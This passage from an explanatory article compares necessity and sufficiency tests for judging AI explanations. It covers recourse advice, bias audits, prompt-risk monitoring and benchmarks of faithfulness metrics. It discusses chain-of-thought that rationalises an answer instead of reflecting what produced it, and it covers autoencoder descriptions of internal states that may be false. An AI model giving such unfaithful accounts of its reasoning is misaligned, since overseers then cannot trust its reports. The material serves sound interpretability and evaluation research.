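These models were explaining a separate rule system's decisions, so the results show how useful their explanations are, not how well they report their own reasoning. A recourse-valid explanation, which cites facts that could reverse the decision, can also leave people unsure what to do. When the researcher asked three small models to say exactly what should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice as written reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time.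 A tester should therefore make the exact change the explanation recommends and check whether it reverses the decision.

### Predictions, audits and monitoring

Sufficiency is the better criterion for someone who wants to predict what a model will do with new inputs, like the broker with other low-income clients, because a reason that holds only when everything else stays the same will often mislead. The most important result is high precision on the inputs they expect to see. Recall also matters if they want to know when the output won't occur. For example, a rule that mentions only bankruptcy correctly predicts 50 of the lender's refusals but misses the other 150.

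When an auditor looks for a forbidden factor, such as gender in a hiring model, any influence may count against the model. Necessity gives the most direct evidence. If changing only the gender reverses a decision, the decision depended on it. Sufficiency is usually too demanding, since gender alone would determine the decision in few models.

But a failed necessity test doesn't show that the model ignores gender. The model might also infer gender from a first name, so that changing only the stated gender or only the name has no effect. The auditor should therefore test the two together. With full access to a simple model, an auditor can also check whether gender belongs to any minimal sufficient set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* describes how Darwiche and Hirth used complete lists of such sets to detect whether classifiers depend on protected features.

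Monitoring can require either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the operator's goal. An operator who wants to catch high-risk prompts needs a list of everything that is enough to make a prompt risky. A list based on necessity would omit any risk that usually appears alongside another one. But if the operator wants to block a behaviour by removing something, necessity matters more, because removal won't work if the model can produce the behaviour another way.

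Counting how often a reason is cited is more reliable in some tasks than in others. Pawar and colleagues found that the number of citations correlated with average necessity at 0.90 and average sufficiency at 0.81 across the 18 client facts in the advisor task. The correlations were only 0.69 and 0.50 across the eight kinds of prompt risk, where the counts gave a misleading picture.

Either test is useful on its own. The necessity test leaves most of the input intact and applies directly to the decision being explained. The sufficiency test can detect a cause that has a backup, and it gives readers a rule they can apply to other cases. Running both shows whether a factor has a backup or works only together with another factor, and makes it harder for a company to report only the more flattering result. The two results don't have to count equally. A tester can decide in advance which criterion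 fits the explanation's purpose, base the verdict on it, and use the other to find out why the explanation passed or failed.

### Checking the tests themselves

The verdict depends on how reliable the tests are, which researchers can check by running them on explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) with a benchmark called Causal Diagnosticity. They create two versions of a model with different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. For example, one version learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first.

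A test's score is how often it rates the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers used four tasks and two models, but found that their edits often failed on a task about analogies. These are the results on the other three tasks:

| Test | What it does | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
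| Early answering | Keeps only the first third | 0.63 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares how input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation | 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |

The filler test, which measures whether the explanation is necessary, was the most reliable. Several other tests performed close to chance. Measuring the change in confidence usually worked better than recording only whether the answer changed. On the fact-checking task with one model, the filler test scored 0.83 when it measured the change in confidence and 0.50 when it didn't. Reducing every result to a pass or a fail can therefore lose most of the useful information.

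In the benchmark's main experiments, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by adding the false fact to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves, so the faithful explanation was also the one that agreed with the prompt. A test might score well on the benchmark by detecting that agreement, which would not help much in judging explanations in ordinary use.

A check against human labels gave a very different result. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains more than 1,000 chains of thought that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to assess a necessity test that removes one step at a time. The test's AUROC was 0.349, which means it tended to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones, and reversing its scores would have made it more accurate.

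They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has only rationalised an answer may depend more on the text. This is another case of a backup hiding a cause. The test did worst on chains with correct answers (0.333), and it was no better than guessing on incorrect ones. A language model that read the chains and judged their faithfulness did better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on incorrect ones.

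The human labels may partly explain this reversal, since people who read a chain can mistake plausibility for faithfulness. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in chains where they had used hints to establish what influenced the answer. The two benchmarks also make different comparisons. Causal Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer to the same question, so the model is equally able to answer without either one. The step-removal test compares chains from different questions, some of which the model could easily answer without a chain. Necessity scores are probably more trustworthy for comparing explanations of one answer than for ranking explanations from different questions.

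Some newer explanations describe a model's internal activity, and they need a different check. Researchers at Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders, which use one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in English and another to reconstruct the state from that description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this score tests only sufficiency. A high score shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does.

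One example is a description that makes two claims. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the state, the second could be false without lowering the score. Sufficiency is narrower here than in the tests on inputs, because it concerns whether the description can recover the state, not whether the state can produce the output.

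The Anthropic researchers found that editing a description can change a model's behaviour. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a model's plan for a rhyme, then used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions to alter the model's activity. The model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence came from the altered output, not the reconstruction score. The Anthropic team also recommends checking descriptions by other methods, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much readers should trust an unchecked description.

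A necessity test would remove the second part of the description and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. This wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would only show whether those words help identify the state, and false words can do that. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim about what the state does and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score provides no support for the claim. If it changes, the tester can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activity, as in the rhyme experiment, and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.
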